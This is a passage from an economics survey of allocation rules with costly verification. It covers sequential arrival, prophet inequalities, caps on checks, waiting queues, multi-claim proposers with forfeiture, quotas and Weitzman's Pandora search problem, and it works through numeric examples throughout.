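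Epitropou and Vohra (2019), in *Dynamic Mechanisms with Verification*, study the simplest case, with one good and n agents who arrive in a fixed order. Each agent reports its type on arrival, and the principal must accept or reject the agent at once. An agent who doesn't get the good can't return. As before, types are independent, a check costs c, and an agent caught lying gets nothing.

Let Pᵢ(t) again be agent i's chance of getting the good with type t, and Qᵢ(t) its chance of getting it after a check. Write Gᵢ for the average number of goods that go to agents before i, which is the sum of E[Pⱼ(tⱼ)] over those agents. The principal chooses all the P and Q to maximize

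Σ E[t·Pᵢ(t) − c·Qᵢ(t)]

subject to three constraints for every agent i and all types t and r:

- Pᵢ(t) ≤ 1 − Gᵢ. An agent can't win more often than it finds the good still available.
- Pᵢ(t) ≥ Pᵢ(r) − Qᵢ(r). This is the usual incentive condition.
- 0 ≤ Qᵢ(t) ≤ Pᵢ(t). The principal checks only agents who would otherwise win.

The first constraint replaces Border's conditions. Since there is only one good, earlier agents have received either 0 or 1 goods, so the average number, Gᵢ, is also the probability that the good is gone. Any probabilities Pᵢ(t) that satisfy the constraint are achievable. If the good is still available when agent i arrives, the principal accepts type t with probability Pᵢ(t)/(1 − Gᵢ), which makes the overall probability Pᵢ(t). The objective and constraints are linear in P and Q, so the problem of deciding over time becomes a linear program.

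Epitropou and Vohra show that the best rule gives each agent i a cutoff and a fixed probability αᵢ. If the good is still available, an agent who reports a type above the cutoff wins it, subject to a check with probability 1 − αᵢ. An agent who reports a type below the cutoff wins with probability αᵢ, and the principal doesn't check. A false high claim therefore succeeds with probability αᵢ, the same chance that an agent below the cutoff has when reporting honestly.

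The payoff is linear in αᵢ, so the principal loses nothing by considering only 0 and 1. Let V be the value of keeping the good for later agents. Setting αᵢ = 1 gives the good to agent i unchecked, which is worth E[t]. Setting αᵢ = 0 means accepting only types above V + c and checking all of them, which is worth E[max(t − c, V)]. The same comparison defined the critical net value t* − c when all agents reported at once. The principal should therefore give agent i the good unchecked if V is below the agent's critical net value, and otherwise give it only if a check confirms a type above V + c.

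### Identical agents

If all types come from the same distribution, only the last agent gets the good without being checked. An unchecked acceptance is worth E[t] whoever receives it, but accepting an earlier agent means the principal can no longer give the good to anyone who comes later. The last agent is therefore the favoured agent. For the other agents, the principal solves a standard stopping problem in which accepting an agent is worth t − c and she can always wait and give the good to the last agent, which is worth E[t].

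With two agents, uniform types and c = 0.08, waiting for the second agent is worth 0.5, so the principal accepts the first if t − 0.08 ≥ 0.5, or t ≥ 0.58. This happens 42% of the time, and accepting then beats waiting by 0.21 on average. The payoff is 0.5 + 0.42 × 0.21, or about 0.588, compared with 0.608 when the principal can compare both reports. The principal makes 0.42 checks on average instead of 0.60, but this saving is smaller than the loss in the winner's average type.

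With more agents, the principal works backwards. With three agents, rejecting the first leaves the two-agent problem, which is worth 0.588, so the first agent has to report at least 0.668.

| Agents | First agent's cutoff | Payoff in sequence | Payoff when the principal compares all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.580 | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| 3 | 0.668 | 0.643 | 0.676 |
| 10 | 0.856 | 0.787 | 0.829 |

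In all three cases the principal keeps about 95% or more of what it could get by comparing reports. When agents differ, the principal may give the good to an early agent without checking its claim. For example, if the second of two agents had a type uniform between 0 and 0.5, waiting for it would be worth only 0.25. This is below the first agent's critical net value of 0.32, so the principal should accept the first agent without a check.

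### At least half of the offline payoff

Prophet inequalities compare a principal who decides in sequence with one who sees everything before deciding. Epitropou and Vohra prove one for costly checks, and their proof is only a few lines long.

The best offline rule, which the principal would use if all agents reported at once, has probabilities P* and Q*. Halving all of them halves the payoff, because the payoff is linear. The incentive condition still holds because both sides shrink by the same factor. The offline rule gives out at most one good, so the halved rule gives out at most half a good on average before agent i arrives. The good is therefore still available with probability at least one half, and the halved rule has to give it to agent i with probability at most P*ᵢ(t)/2, which is no more than one half. The halved rule is therefore feasible in sequence, so the best online rule earns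 at least half the best offline payoff.

The proof doesn't assume identical distributions or a favourable order of arrival. It also holds in a second version of the model where, as in Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, checks are free but penalties are limited. If the principal can take back 60% of the prize, for instance, weak agents must win at least 40% as often as strong ones. This constraint also still holds when all the winning probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, so the guarantee is again one half.

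The halved rule is used only in the proof. In the two-agent example it would earn 0.304, while the best online rule earns 0.588. But no better general guarantee is possible. *The Stationary Prophet Inequality Problem* (2021) gives the standard example showing this for a problem without private information, in which the first option is certain to be worth 1 and the second is very valuable but very unlikely.

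Checking costs have little effect on this. Suppose the second agent has a type of 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, and a check costs c = 0.08. A principal who hears both reports takes the second agent if it passes a check and the first agent otherwise, for a payoff of 1.989. If the agents arrive in sequence, the principal can accept the first for 1 or gamble on the second, which is also worth 1 on average.

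The guarantee may be lower when acceptances must satisfy several constraints at once. *Prophet Inequalities via Linear Programming* (2026) proves a guarantee of one third for two constraints and one quarter for three, in a setting with independently drawn rewards and no incentive problems.

### Why several goods are harder

With two goods, the average number already given out no longer determines the chance that one remains. Suppose the first two agents receive one good between them on average. If they always receive exactly one, a good is always left for the third agent, but if they are equally likely to receive both goods or neither, one is left only half the time. The first constraint in the linear program is the same in both cases, so the principal has to keep track of how many goods are left.

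When each check costs c, the principal can decide by working backwards. Let V be the value of having all the current goods for the later agents, and V′ the value of having one fewer. Giving a good to the current agent therefore means losing V − V′. As with one good, the principal accepts the agent unchecked if V − V′ is below the agent's critical net value, and otherwise accepts the agent after a check if the agent's type is at least V − V′ + c.

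In the running example with three agents, two goods and c = 0.08, rejecting the first agent leaves a good for each of the other two, worth 1.00 in total. Accepting the first agent leaves one good for the other two, worth 0.588. The difference, 0.412, is above the critical net value of 0.32, so the first agent gets a good only if a check confirms a type of at least 0.492. The payoff is about 1.129, compared with 1.148 when all three report at once.

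The guarantee of one half extends to several goods, although the linear program doesn't. If the principal halves the best offline rule for m goods, it gives out at most m/2 goods on average. If all m goods were gone more than half the time when some agent arrived, the average would exceed m/2. So each agent finds at least one good left at least half the time, which is all the proof requires. With many goods, one half is probably far too pessimistic, because the number given out stays close to its average.

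### A fixed stock of checks

Taori adapts Erlanson and Kleiner's model, which has a hard cap on checks, so that agents arrive one at a time. Each decision can depend on how many agents, goods and checks are left.

While goods outnumber checks, the principal does equally well by accepting the current agent unchecked or by accepting it only if it reports above a cutoff and passes a check. Any lottery between the two is also optimal. Some goods will have to be allocated without a check, and because the agents are identical, it doesn't matter which. Once the remaining goods and checks are equal, the principal should accept nobody without a check until only as many agents as goods remain. Accepting an agent unchecked before then would leave the principal with a spare check.

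One optimal rule is therefore for the principal to accept the first m − k agents unchecked and fill the other k places selectively. In the running example with one check, the first agent gets a good, which is worth 0.5 on average. The second agent gets the other good if its type is above 0.5 and it passes the check. Otherwise the third agent gets it. This second good is worth 0.625 on average, so the total is 1.125. Checking the first agent instead, with a cutoff of 0.5, gives the same total.

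The cutoffs are higher when more agents are still to come and lower when more goods or checks are left. With three agents and uniform types, the cutoff is 0.625 for one good and one check, 0.5 for two goods and one check, and 0.375 for two goods and two checks.

| Checks (three agents, two goods) | All report at once | In sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.223 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.195 |

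When proposals arrive one at a time, the first check adds a little over half as much value as when everyone reports at once, and the second adds more than twice as much. The first check loses value because it no longer deters everyone from lying. Taori requires honesty to be the best strategy for an agent who knows how many goods and checks remain, and once the check has been used, such an agent has no reason to be honest.

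Taori leaves open what happens if the principal doesn't reveal whether a check is still available. The running example suggests that secrecy could be worth a lot. Suppose agent 2 can't see what happened to agent 1, and the principal uses this rule:

- Agent 1 wins after a check if it reports at least 0.5. Otherwise it gets nothing.
- If agent 1 won, agent 2 gets the other good unchecked if it reports at least 0.5. Otherwise agent 3 gets it.
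- If agent 1 lost, there is a good for each of the others, but the principal still checks agent 2 if it reports at least 0.5.

A weak agent 2 that reports honestly wins half the time, when agent 1 has lost. If it claims a high type, it also wins half the time, when agent 1 has won and no check is left. It therefore gains nothing by lying, and the payoff is 1.188, almost as much as with two checks. But the rule depends heavily on commitment, because the check on agent 2 never changes who wins when reports are honest.

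These models also fix the order of arrival. If agents could choose when to apply, weak ones would try to be among the first m − k under the simple rule. The principal could spread the unchecked places through the sequence without doing any worse, but Taori's results don't cover agents who time their applications.

Inspection games are an older way to study a limited number of checks over time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes Dresher's game, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods. The inspector's opponent can count the inspections and commits at most one violation. In the version the paper solves, the inspector's equilibrium strategy depends only on the number of periods and inspections left. The inspector does better if it can commit to a strategy in advance, much as the principal does here.

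### When agents can wait

Many real programmes have waiting lists, so a strong applicant who arrives at a bad moment can wait. In *Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers*, Chen and Li (2026) let agents and goods arrive at random times. The principal loses some payoff for every agent it keeps waiting and every good it keeps in stock, but the agents don't mind waiting. Chen and Li look for the rule with the highest long-run average payoff.

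The paper relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the principal can't hold goods back while agents are waiting, which the paper defends as a legal or political constraint in areas such as public housing. The second is that there are enough low types that accepting without checking isn't worthwhile. When goods can be stored, this condition is that E[min(t, c)] is at most zero, so some types must be harmful to accept. In the running example this average is 0.077, so the condition fails. When goods can't be stored, a high enough waiting cost can take the place of harmful types.

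Under these assumptions, the best rule uses cutoffs that depend on the queue and the stock:

- When agents are waiting, a newcomer needs a higher type to lengthen the queue the longer it already is. If the lowest-ranked agent in the queue no longer meets the cutoff for a longer queue, a better newcomer takes its place.
- When a good arrives, it goes to the agent with the highest report in the queue.
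- When goods are in stock, the principal accepts an arriving agent above a cutoff that falls as the stock grows.

The principal checks an agent only when it is about to give that agent a good, because an earlier check might be wasted if a better applicant later displaces the agent. Every agent who receives a good has to pass a check, so no agent can gain by lying, even one who knows the state of the queue.

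Suppose goods can't be stored, one arrives each month on average, and keeping an agent waiting costs 0.35 a month. With uniform types and a checking cost of c = 0.08, an agent can join an empty queue if its type is at least 0.08 + 0.35 = 0.43, the cost of the check plus the average cost of waiting for the next good. The paper's upper bound implies that the queue never holds more than three agents. More frequent applications raise the later cutoffs but don't change the first, because the principal can always drop a waiting agent when a better one arrives.

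The principal's payoff approaches that of a static rule with a single cutoff if agents and goods both arrive very frequently, or if the cost of waiting or storage becomes negligible. When agents outnumber goods, the cutoff is the larger of t* and the type at which the agents above it would use up all the goods. With two goods for every three agents and c = 0.08, the cutoff is t* = 0.4. Agents below the cutoff receive a good with probability 1/6, and the payoff is 1.18 for every three agents, compared with 1.129 when three agents arrive in strict sequence.

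### One agent who keeps searching

Sometimes the proposals all come from the same agent. Li and Libgober (2026), in *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality*, use the example of a chief executive (the agent) who looks for a company to buy and brings candidates to the board (the principal). In each period the agent finds a new project, which has high quality with probability q. A high-quality project is worth h to the principal, and a low-quality one is worth l. The principal can accept only one project. The agent wants a project accepted, whatever its quality, and preferably soon. Both discount payoffs by a factor δ per period.

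If a check costs no more than h, the best rule has a deadline. Before it, the principal accepts only projects that the agent reports as high quality and checks some of them at random. If it catches a lie, it never accepts anything from this agent. At the deadline it accepts whatever the agent has, unchecked. The number of periods is

(1 − q)·(δ·r − l) / (q·c·(1 − δ))

rounded up, where r is the average quality of a project. Cheaper checks therefore lead to a longer search.

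The chance of a check falls as the deadline approaches. An agent with a poor project can lie now or wait, and waiting becomes more attractive as certain acceptance gets closer. The agent then has more to lose from being caught, so a lower chance of a check is enough to deter lying. With h = 1, l = 0, q = 0.5, δ = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the deadline is the fourth period.

| Period | Value to the agent of waiting | Chance of a check on a high report |
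|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.312 |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.280 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 4 | – | 0 |

In each of the first three periods, the probability that a lie goes unchecked equals the probability that waiting succeeds. The principal gets about 0.70, compared with 0.50 if it accepted the first project unseen and 0.83 if checks were free.

The pattern can reverse when time is short and a bad project is worse than none. The principal then accepts no project at the end without checking it, so the agent's prospects get worse over time and the checks have to become more frequent. If l = −1, c = 0.25 and there are three periods, with the other values unchanged, the principal checks high reports with probability 0.44, then 0.60, then 1.

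A check that costs more than h may still be useful, but only later in the search. The principal begins without checks and deters lies by sometimes responding to a high report with a permanent refusal. Checks come later because they guarantee that an honest high report succeeds, and the prospect of this makes the agent more patient in all the earlier periods.

Permanent refusal is a harsh threat, and a principal might not want to carry it out. Li and Libgober show that the declining pattern still holds if the principal can renegotiate and so restarts the search after catching a lie. In the four-period example, the pattern also holds if the principal can commit only one period at a time, though the principal must still carry out the checks it has announced for that period.

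## Many claims from a single proposer

A research group may submit ten proposals to the same funder, and a supplier may make a dozen claims about one product. A single proposer can coordinate its lies by deciding to overstate everything, whereas separate agents all lie only if each expects the others to, as in the bad equilibria that Das and colleagues study. The single proposer also has more to lose, because the principal can respond to one false claim by rejecting all of its proposals.

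In some cases the proposer has no motive to lie. Suppose all three proposals in the running example come from one proposer that values every acceptance equally, and the principal always fills both places. The proposer gets two acceptances whatever it says, so the principal can ask for the best two and expect the full 1.25 without checking, compared with 1.00 from three separate agents. But because the proposer is indifferent about which two are accepted, even a slight preference for a poor proposal would change its answer. It also has a motive to lie when the number of acceptances depends on its claims, as when the principal wants to accept every good proposal and leave the other places empty.

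### One lie forfeits everything

Suppose the proposer has some good proposals and some bad ones. The principal randomly chooses k of the proposals that the proposer calls good and checks them. If every check confirms the claim, the principal accepts all the proposals that the proposer called good. If any check exposes a lie, it rejects them all.

If the proposer presents l bad proposals as good, it succeeds only when all k checks land on the a good ones. Write C(a, k) for the number of ways to choose k proposals from a. The proposer's expected number of acceptances is then

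(a + l)·C(a, k)/C(a + l, k)

With one check, this expression equals (a + l)·a/(a + l) = a, whatever l is. Each extra lie raises the prize and lowers the chance of winning it by the same factor, so the proposer gains nothing by lying. With two checks, the expression is a(a − 1)/(a + l − 1), which is less than a whenever the proposer has at least one good proposal and tells at least one lie. More checks lower it further.

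| Checks (5 good proposals) | Acceptances if honest | With 1 false claim | With 5 false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.83 |

If ten separate agents made the same ten claims, the five with bad proposals would have nothing to lose, and a single check would catch each of them only 10% of the time. This is why a hard cap on checks led to a lottery when the agents were separate. A single proposer's good proposals act as the fine in Estornell and colleagues' model. A proposer that adds one lie to *a* good proposals risks a fine worth *a* goods, so with f = *a* and m = *a* + 1 winners, their condition (1 + f)·k/m ≥ 1 becomes k ≥ 1.

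### When the threat fails

With one check the proposer only breaks even, so any small advantage makes lying worthwhile. One such advantage is a bad proposal that the proposer values more than a good one, perhaps because it is easier to carry out. Suppose a bad proposal is worth w good ones to the proposer. Adding one false claim pays if

w > ak/(a + 1 − k)

With one check, any w above 1 is enough. With two checks and five good proposals, w has to exceed 2.5.

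The proposer's attitude to risk also matters. With five lies and one check, it gives up five certain acceptances for an even chance of ten or none, which a cautious proposer would refuse. A proposer that needs eight acceptances to keep its staff would take the gamble, since honesty would get it only five. If it adds three false proposals to its five good ones, its chance of getting all eight accepted is 62.5% with one check and about 36% with two. More checks lower that chance, but the proposer still has a motive to lie until k exceeds five.

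The proposer must also be unable to predict the checks. If it knows which claims the principal will check, it can safely lie about all the others. With only one check, even a rough idea of where the principal will look can make lying worthwhile. If the proposer puts its five lies where the principal seldom looks, so that the check exposes one 40% of the time instead of 50%, it gets six acceptances on average. With two random checks, a little predictability does less harm, because the chance of exposure would have to fall from 78% to below 50% before lying became worthwhile.

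Imperfect checks cause two different problems. If a check misses a false claim with probability d, a liar facing one check expects a + l·d acceptances, so lying pays however small d is. With two checks, five good proposals and d = 10%, the expected number is

(20 + 0.99l + 0.01l²)/(l + 4)

This number falls at first, but it exceeds five again once the proposer makes more than 401 false claims. A proposer that can produce claims with almost no effort might make that many, and one with no good proposals would lose nothing by doing so. Checks can also wrongly fail good proposals. If this happens 5% of the time, an honest proposer loses its whole batch almost 10% of the time with two checks and 23% of the time with five.

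The principal also has to be willing to carry out its threat to reject the whole batch. When a proposer claims that all ten proposals are good but only five are, and the principal exposes one lie, five of the other nine are still worth accepting. But if the principal rejected only the claims it found to be false, two checks would remove one proposal on average, and the liar would keep nine, compared with five for an honest proposer.

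Finally, the forfeiture has to cover everything the proposer submits. Suppose the proposer submits five good proposals under one name and five bad ones under another, and the principal checks one of the ten at random. Half the time the check exposes a lie, but it voids only the five bad proposals, so the proposer gets 7.5 acceptances on average. To prevent this, the principal has to know which names belong to the same proposer. The same question arises for copies of one AI model.

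### Learning everything from one check

The one-check calculation is a special case of a result in Carroll and Egorov's *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (2019). A sender has several pieces of private information and wants to make the best possible impression. Carroll and Egorov study when a receiver who can verify only one piece can still learn all of them.

Their first example is a firm hiring a programmer. The candidate's skills in mathematics and coding are x and y, each uniform between 0 and 1, and he wants the firm to believe that x + y is as high as possible. If the firm chooses which skill to test, it learns only his level in that skill. If the candidate chooses, the firm also learns that his other skill is weaker.

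The firm can learn the candidate's level in both skills by asking him for the ratio p = x/(x + y) and then testing mathematics with probability p and coding otherwise. It infers the untested skill from the test result and the reported ratio. Suppose x = 0.6 and y = 0.2. An honest candidate reports p = 0.75, and either test leads the firm to the correct total of 0.8. If he reports 0.5 instead, the firm believes the total is 1.2 after a mathematics test and 0.4 after a coding test. The two tests are equally likely, so the average is still 0.8.

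When the proposer's payoff is a sum of values, one for each claim, a principal with a single check learns everything if the probability of checking each claim is proportional to its value to the proposer. Carroll and Egorov prove that no other way of using the check achieves this. If all good proposals are worth the same to the proposer, the rule is an ordinary random check. But suppose three proposals would bring the proposer 3, 1 and 1, and the largest is bad. An honest proposer gets 2. Claiming that all three are good brings 5 unless the bad one is checked. If the principal checked all three with equal probability, the lie would bring 5 × 2/3 = 3.33 on average. If the principal checks the largest with probability 3/5, the lie brings 5 × 2/5 = 2, no more than honesty. The principal therefore has to know what each acceptance is worth to the proposer, but not how likely the proposals are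 to be good.

The method also works when each extra success adds less to the proposer's payoff, and a rule that works for a risk-neutral proposer still works for a risk-averse one. The method fails when claims are worth more together than separately. Suppose two proposals are worth something to the proposer only if the principal accepts both. A proposer with only one good proposal gets nothing by being honest, so the principal must always check the bad one, which it can't do with a single check when either might be bad. The proposer that needs eight acceptances poses the same problem on a larger scale.

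The ratio method has some advantages over forfeiture. A candidate who slightly misjudges his own skill shifts the firm's estimate only a little, whereas under a strict forfeiture rule he would lose everything. The firm also has a reason to run the test even if it has a small cost, because the firm can't tell how good the candidate is from the ratio alone, as it could from a full report. The strict rule fails when test results are noisy, but Carroll and Egorov report an example in which the ratio method still reveals almost everything if the noise is small.

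Forfeiture is still realistic in some settings. Carroll and Egorov mention that an insurer that proves one claim false might not have to pay any of the others.

### One decision that depends on several claims

Sometimes all the claims support one request, and the principal can only say yes or no. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a speaker who always wants a yes and a listener who can check at most one aspect of the case. The listener wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

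Suppose an employer wants to hire a candidate only if he did well in both of his last two jobs, but has time to call only one former employer. Three types of candidate matter here: those who did well in both jobs, only the first, or only the second. The probabilities of a mistake with these three types must add up to at least 1. Rejecting a candidate who did well in both is a mistake. If the employer instead accepts his claims after checking the first job, a candidate who did well only in that job could have made the same claims and been hired. The same is true of the second job. Glazer and Rubinstein call this constraint the L-principle, after the shape the three types make on a grid.

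For any problem with two aspects and finitely many types, minimizing the expected number of mistakes subject to these constraints gives the best rule. This rule never needs more randomness than one flip of a fair coin. After a claim that deserves acceptance, each side of the coin means rejecting the claim, checking the first aspect or checking the second.

Listening to the speaker can substantially reduce mistakes. Suppose both aspects are uniform between 0 and 1, and the request should be accepted if they add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker and accepts if the first aspect is at least 1/2 makes a mistake 25% of the time. If she instead accepts only when the speaker shows her one aspect that is at least 2/3, she makes a mistake about 17% of the time, and no rule does better.

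With two aspects, the best rule errs at most a third of the time. If a share δ of requests deserve acceptance, rejecting everything errs with probability δ, and checking one aspect at random errs with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these is at most 1/3 for any δ.

Glazer and Rubinstein also show that the listener doesn't need to commit to the best rule, because some pattern of lies by the speaker makes the listener willing to follow the rule anyway. In the hiring example, suppose all four combinations of good and bad jobs are equally likely, and both types of candidate with one good job claim to have two. After confirming one job, the employer believes the candidate deserves the post with probability one half, so it is willing to hire. Unlike the rules for separate agents, this rule works without commitment because some claims are false and the check is informative.

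A single check becomes less useful as the number of requirements grows. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, study a seller whose product has several attributes, each good or bad, and a buyer who can check one. They show that a product with j − 1 good attributes must sell, on average, at least (j − 1)/j times as often as one with j. The weaker product's seller can copy the stronger one's message, and the buyer notices only if she checks the one attribute that differs. If proposals have to meet five criteria, those that meet four must succeed, on average, at least 80% as often as those that meet all five. The bound follows from the seller's incentives alone, so it would also apply to a buyer who could commit.

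One check is enough when the principal decides on each proposal separately, but not when it makes a single decision based on several criteria. A proposer with four good proposals out of five gets four acceptances by being honest and would risk losing them by lying. If a single proposal meets four criteria out of five and the principal insists on all five, an honest proposer gets nothing, so it has no acceptance to lose by lying.

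Ball and Gao assume that the buyer can't commit, and find that the seller can still benefit from talking. In one kind of equilibrium, the seller names her best s attributes without saying how good they are, and the buyer checks one of these at random and buys if it is good. In their example with four attributes, the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and the product is worth that number to the buyer. At a price of 1.5, the seller can name just her best attribute and sell 80% of the time, compared with 50% if she says nothing. At a price of 2.2, the buyer wouldn't be willing to check a single recommended attribute, so the seller has to name three and sells 60% of the time. Similar equilibria exist when the buyer can check several attributes. In a related model in *Selected Facts*, the sender's best equilibrium sometimes has her reveal a weaker fact rather than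 her strongest, so the receiver has to consider that she may be understating her case.

### Quotas on claims

The principal can also limit how many strong claims a proposer makes. Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007) shows that such limits can replace both payments and checks when the same people face many similar decisions.

In one of their examples, two people vote between two options, and each may care a little or a lot. In a single vote, both would claim to care a lot. If they face many such votes, the rules can require each person to report strong feelings on exactly half of them, the share that the known distribution predicts. Claiming to care a lot about one vote then means giving up that claim on another, so people use it where it matters most to them. As the number of decisions grows, the share of wrong decisions goes to zero,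 and people's payoffs in every equilibrium approach the intended ones.

The result assumes that the decisions are independent, that payoffs add up across them and that the designer knows how often each type occurs. The intended rule must also be efficient for the people taking part. Jackson and Sonnenschein use efficiency to show that nobody gains by swapping reports between decisions, since an efficient rule leaves no swap that would help one person without hurting the others.

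In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) work out how well quotas perform when the number of decisions is limited. In one example, a manager decides which of an employee's projects should get a resource such as computing power. The employee can request it for a fixed share of the projects. If fewer projects than expected need the resource, the employee uses the spare requests on others, and if more need it, some go without. When there are only two types, such as projects that need the resource and projects that don't, the share of wrong decisions is at most the gap between the quota and the true share.

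Suppose each proposal is good with probability one half and the quota is half of the proposals. The number of good proposals then differs from the quota by an average of 1.23 out of 10, 3.98 out of 100 and 12.6 out of 1,000. If the proposer prefers to have its good proposals accepted, this difference is the number of wrong decisions, so the error rate falls from about 12% to 4% and then to 1.3%.

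A bad estimate of the true share causes errors that more decisions can't remove. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no way of linking decisions can make the same useful rule work for every distribution in a range, even a small one. Quotas offer the best possible guarantee when the estimate is wrong, and small mistakes do limited harm. If a prescription quota is one percentage point too low for patients' needs, a doctor with many patients gives the wrong treatment to fewer than 2% of them.

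A larger difficulty for a principal choosing proposals is that types in these models describe what the agent wants, while types here describe what the principal wants. If the proposer values all acceptances equally, a quota leaves it indifferent about which proposals to name. If it slightly prefers the bad ones, a quota of five out of ten can bring the principal five bad proposals. The principal then needs checks as well, and two random checks with forfeiture would deter this proposer. If five of its proposals are good, naming five bad ones instead would certainly fail, and replacing even one good proposal with a bad one would fail 40% of the time.

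Forfeiture can work without an estimate of how many proposals are good. If the principal expects five good proposals out of ten but the proposer has eight, a quota of five excludes at least three of them. With two checks and forfeiture, the proposer can safely claim all eight. A generous cap on the number of claims is still useful, because when checks are imperfect the proposer may otherwise gain by making a very large number of false claims. With a cap of 20, two checks and a 10% chance of missing each lie, a proposer that adds 15 false claims to its five good ones gets about two acceptances on average, whereas it would get five by being honest. A proposer with no good proposals that makes 20 false claims gets 0.2 on average.

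## Checking proposals without relying on claims

Checking a proposal can show the principal what it is worth, and the prospect of a check can deter proposers from exaggerating. In the rules for separate agents, checks only deter exaggeration, because when everyone is honest each check confirms a report the principal already has. But some proposals come without a claim, or with an uninformative one because every proposer calls its work excellent. The principal can then use checks only to learn what proposals are worth, so it faces a search problem in which it is the only decision-maker.

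### Weitzman's rule

Weitzman solved the basic case in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). The principal wants to accept one of n proposals. For each type of proposal, it knows how likely each value is. It can check proposals one at a time, in any order, at a cost c that may differ between them. It can stop at any time and accept the best proposal it has checked, but it can't accept an unchecked one. Economists call this Pandora's problem because Weitzman described the options as closed boxes.

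Each proposal has a reservation value σ, which solves

σ = E[max(t, σ)] − c

A proposal's reservation value is the σ at which a principal who already has something worth σ is indifferent between stopping and paying to check the proposal. Weitzman proved that the principal should check the proposal with the highest reservation value next, and stop once the best type it has found exceeds the reservation value of every unchecked proposal.

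It can be best to start with the option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 20%, and otherwise nothing. If we leave out the delays and interest in his version, alpha alone is worth 62.5 and omega alone only 28. But alpha's reservation value is 70 and omega's is 140, so the firm should start with omega. If it started with alpha, it would develop omega even after the better result, since 100 is less than 140. Starting with omega leads to the same final choice and avoids alpha's development cost when omega succeeds, which happens one time in five. The firm gets 78 on average instead of 75.

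The reservation value depends only on the upper part of the distribution, so making a proposal riskier without changing its average never lowers its reservation value. The favoured agent's cutoff t* depends only on the lower part. Greater uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for checking a proposal early and weakens the case for giving it a place without a check.

Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, give a short argument for Weitzman's rule, due to Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl. By the definition of the reservation value σ, the cost of checking a proposal equals the average amount by which its type t exceeds σ. We can therefore replace the cost of each check with the loss of any excess over σ, which leaves a capped type of min(t, σ). The principal gives up the excess on every proposal it checks but receives it only on the one it accepts,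 so no rule can earn more than the average of the highest capped type. Weitzman's rule earns exactly that, because it always accepts a checked proposal whose type exceeds σ. The scores for priced checks came from a similar argument, which raised low types to t* instead of lowering high ones to σ.

A hard cap on checks is a problem here too because, as Weitzman points out, his rule doesn't determine which k proposals the principal should check. If the firm has only one check, it should develop alpha, even though omega has the higher reservation value. Once the principal has chosen k proposals, the rule does give the best order for checking them.

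### Accepting a proposal unchecked

Weitzman's principal can accept only what it has checked. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2018) drops this requirement, which makes the problem much harder.

When the principal has a single proposal and a fallback, the best choice depends on how much the fallback is worth. Doval gives each proposal a second number, the backup value, which solves the same equation as the favoured agent's cutoff t*. The principal should accept the proposal unchecked if the fallback is worth less than t*, check the proposal if the fallback is worth between t* and σ, and keep the fallback if it is worth more than σ. For a uniform type and c = 0.08, t* is 0.4 and σ is 0.6.

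With two such proposals and one place, the principal should check one and then use its type as the fallback when considering the other. This yields 0.549 on average, compared with 0.528 if the principal must check any proposal it accepts and 0.608 if it can use claims.

When proposals differ, the option to accept one unchecked can change the best order for checking them. In one of Doval's examples, a student has offers from two schools and can visit each at a cost of 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 with probabilities 25%, 50% and 25%. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. A has the higher reservation value, 4 against 2.5, so under Weitzman's rule the student visits A first. But if the student can accept a school unseen, starting with B is better, because if B turns out to be worthless, the student can choose A without paying for a second visit. The expected payoff after visit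 costs is 2.625 when starting with B and about 2.56 when starting with A.

If the student also has a fallback worth 2, starting with A is better again, since it yields about 2.69 while starting with B still yields 2.625. The student could have found that fallback on an earlier visit, so the best order can depend on what the student has already found. Doval finds that Weitzman's order is still best in some cases, such as when all checks cost the same and any two proposals differ only in that one is a riskier version of the other.

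### How hard the problem is

Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, prove that finding the best rule is NP-hard, even if every type is 0, 1/2 or 1. This means that probably no method solves all large cases quickly. They show that choosing which proposals to check early can be as hard as splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, a well-known hard problem.

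The best rule nevertheless has a fairly simple form, which Fu and colleagues found independently of Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*. The principal picks one proposal that it might accept unchecked, and an order in which to check some of the others first. If one of those exceeds its threshold, the principal switches to Weitzman's rule for everything that remains, including the proposal it had set aside. If none does, it accepts that proposal unchecked. At most one proposal can win without a check, much as there is a single favoured agent when proposers make claims. The order is hard to find. When agents make claims and each check has a cost, the principal only has to calculate one cutoff for each agent, so honest reports also make its calculations easier.

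Simple rules come close to the best one:

- The better of two extreme rules, checking everything before accepting it and checking nothing, earns at least half of the best payoff. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg explain that the first extreme earns at least as much as the best rule gets from checked proposals, and the second at least as much as it gets from unchecked ones.
- A committing rule decides at the start which proposal, if any, the principal will never check, and requires a check before accepting any other. There are only n + 1 ways to do this, and Weitzman's rule solves each of them. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg showed that the best one earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best payoff. Beyhaghi and Cai raised this to 80% for all distributions, which is the most that committing rules can guarantee.
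- Both 2022 papers give methods that come within any chosen share ε of the best payoff. The running time grows at a manageable rate with the number of proposals but can grow very quickly as ε shrinks.

In the example with two uniform types, the best committing rule sets one proposal aside and checks the other, accepting it if its type is above 0.5. This yields 0.545, or 99% of the best payoff.

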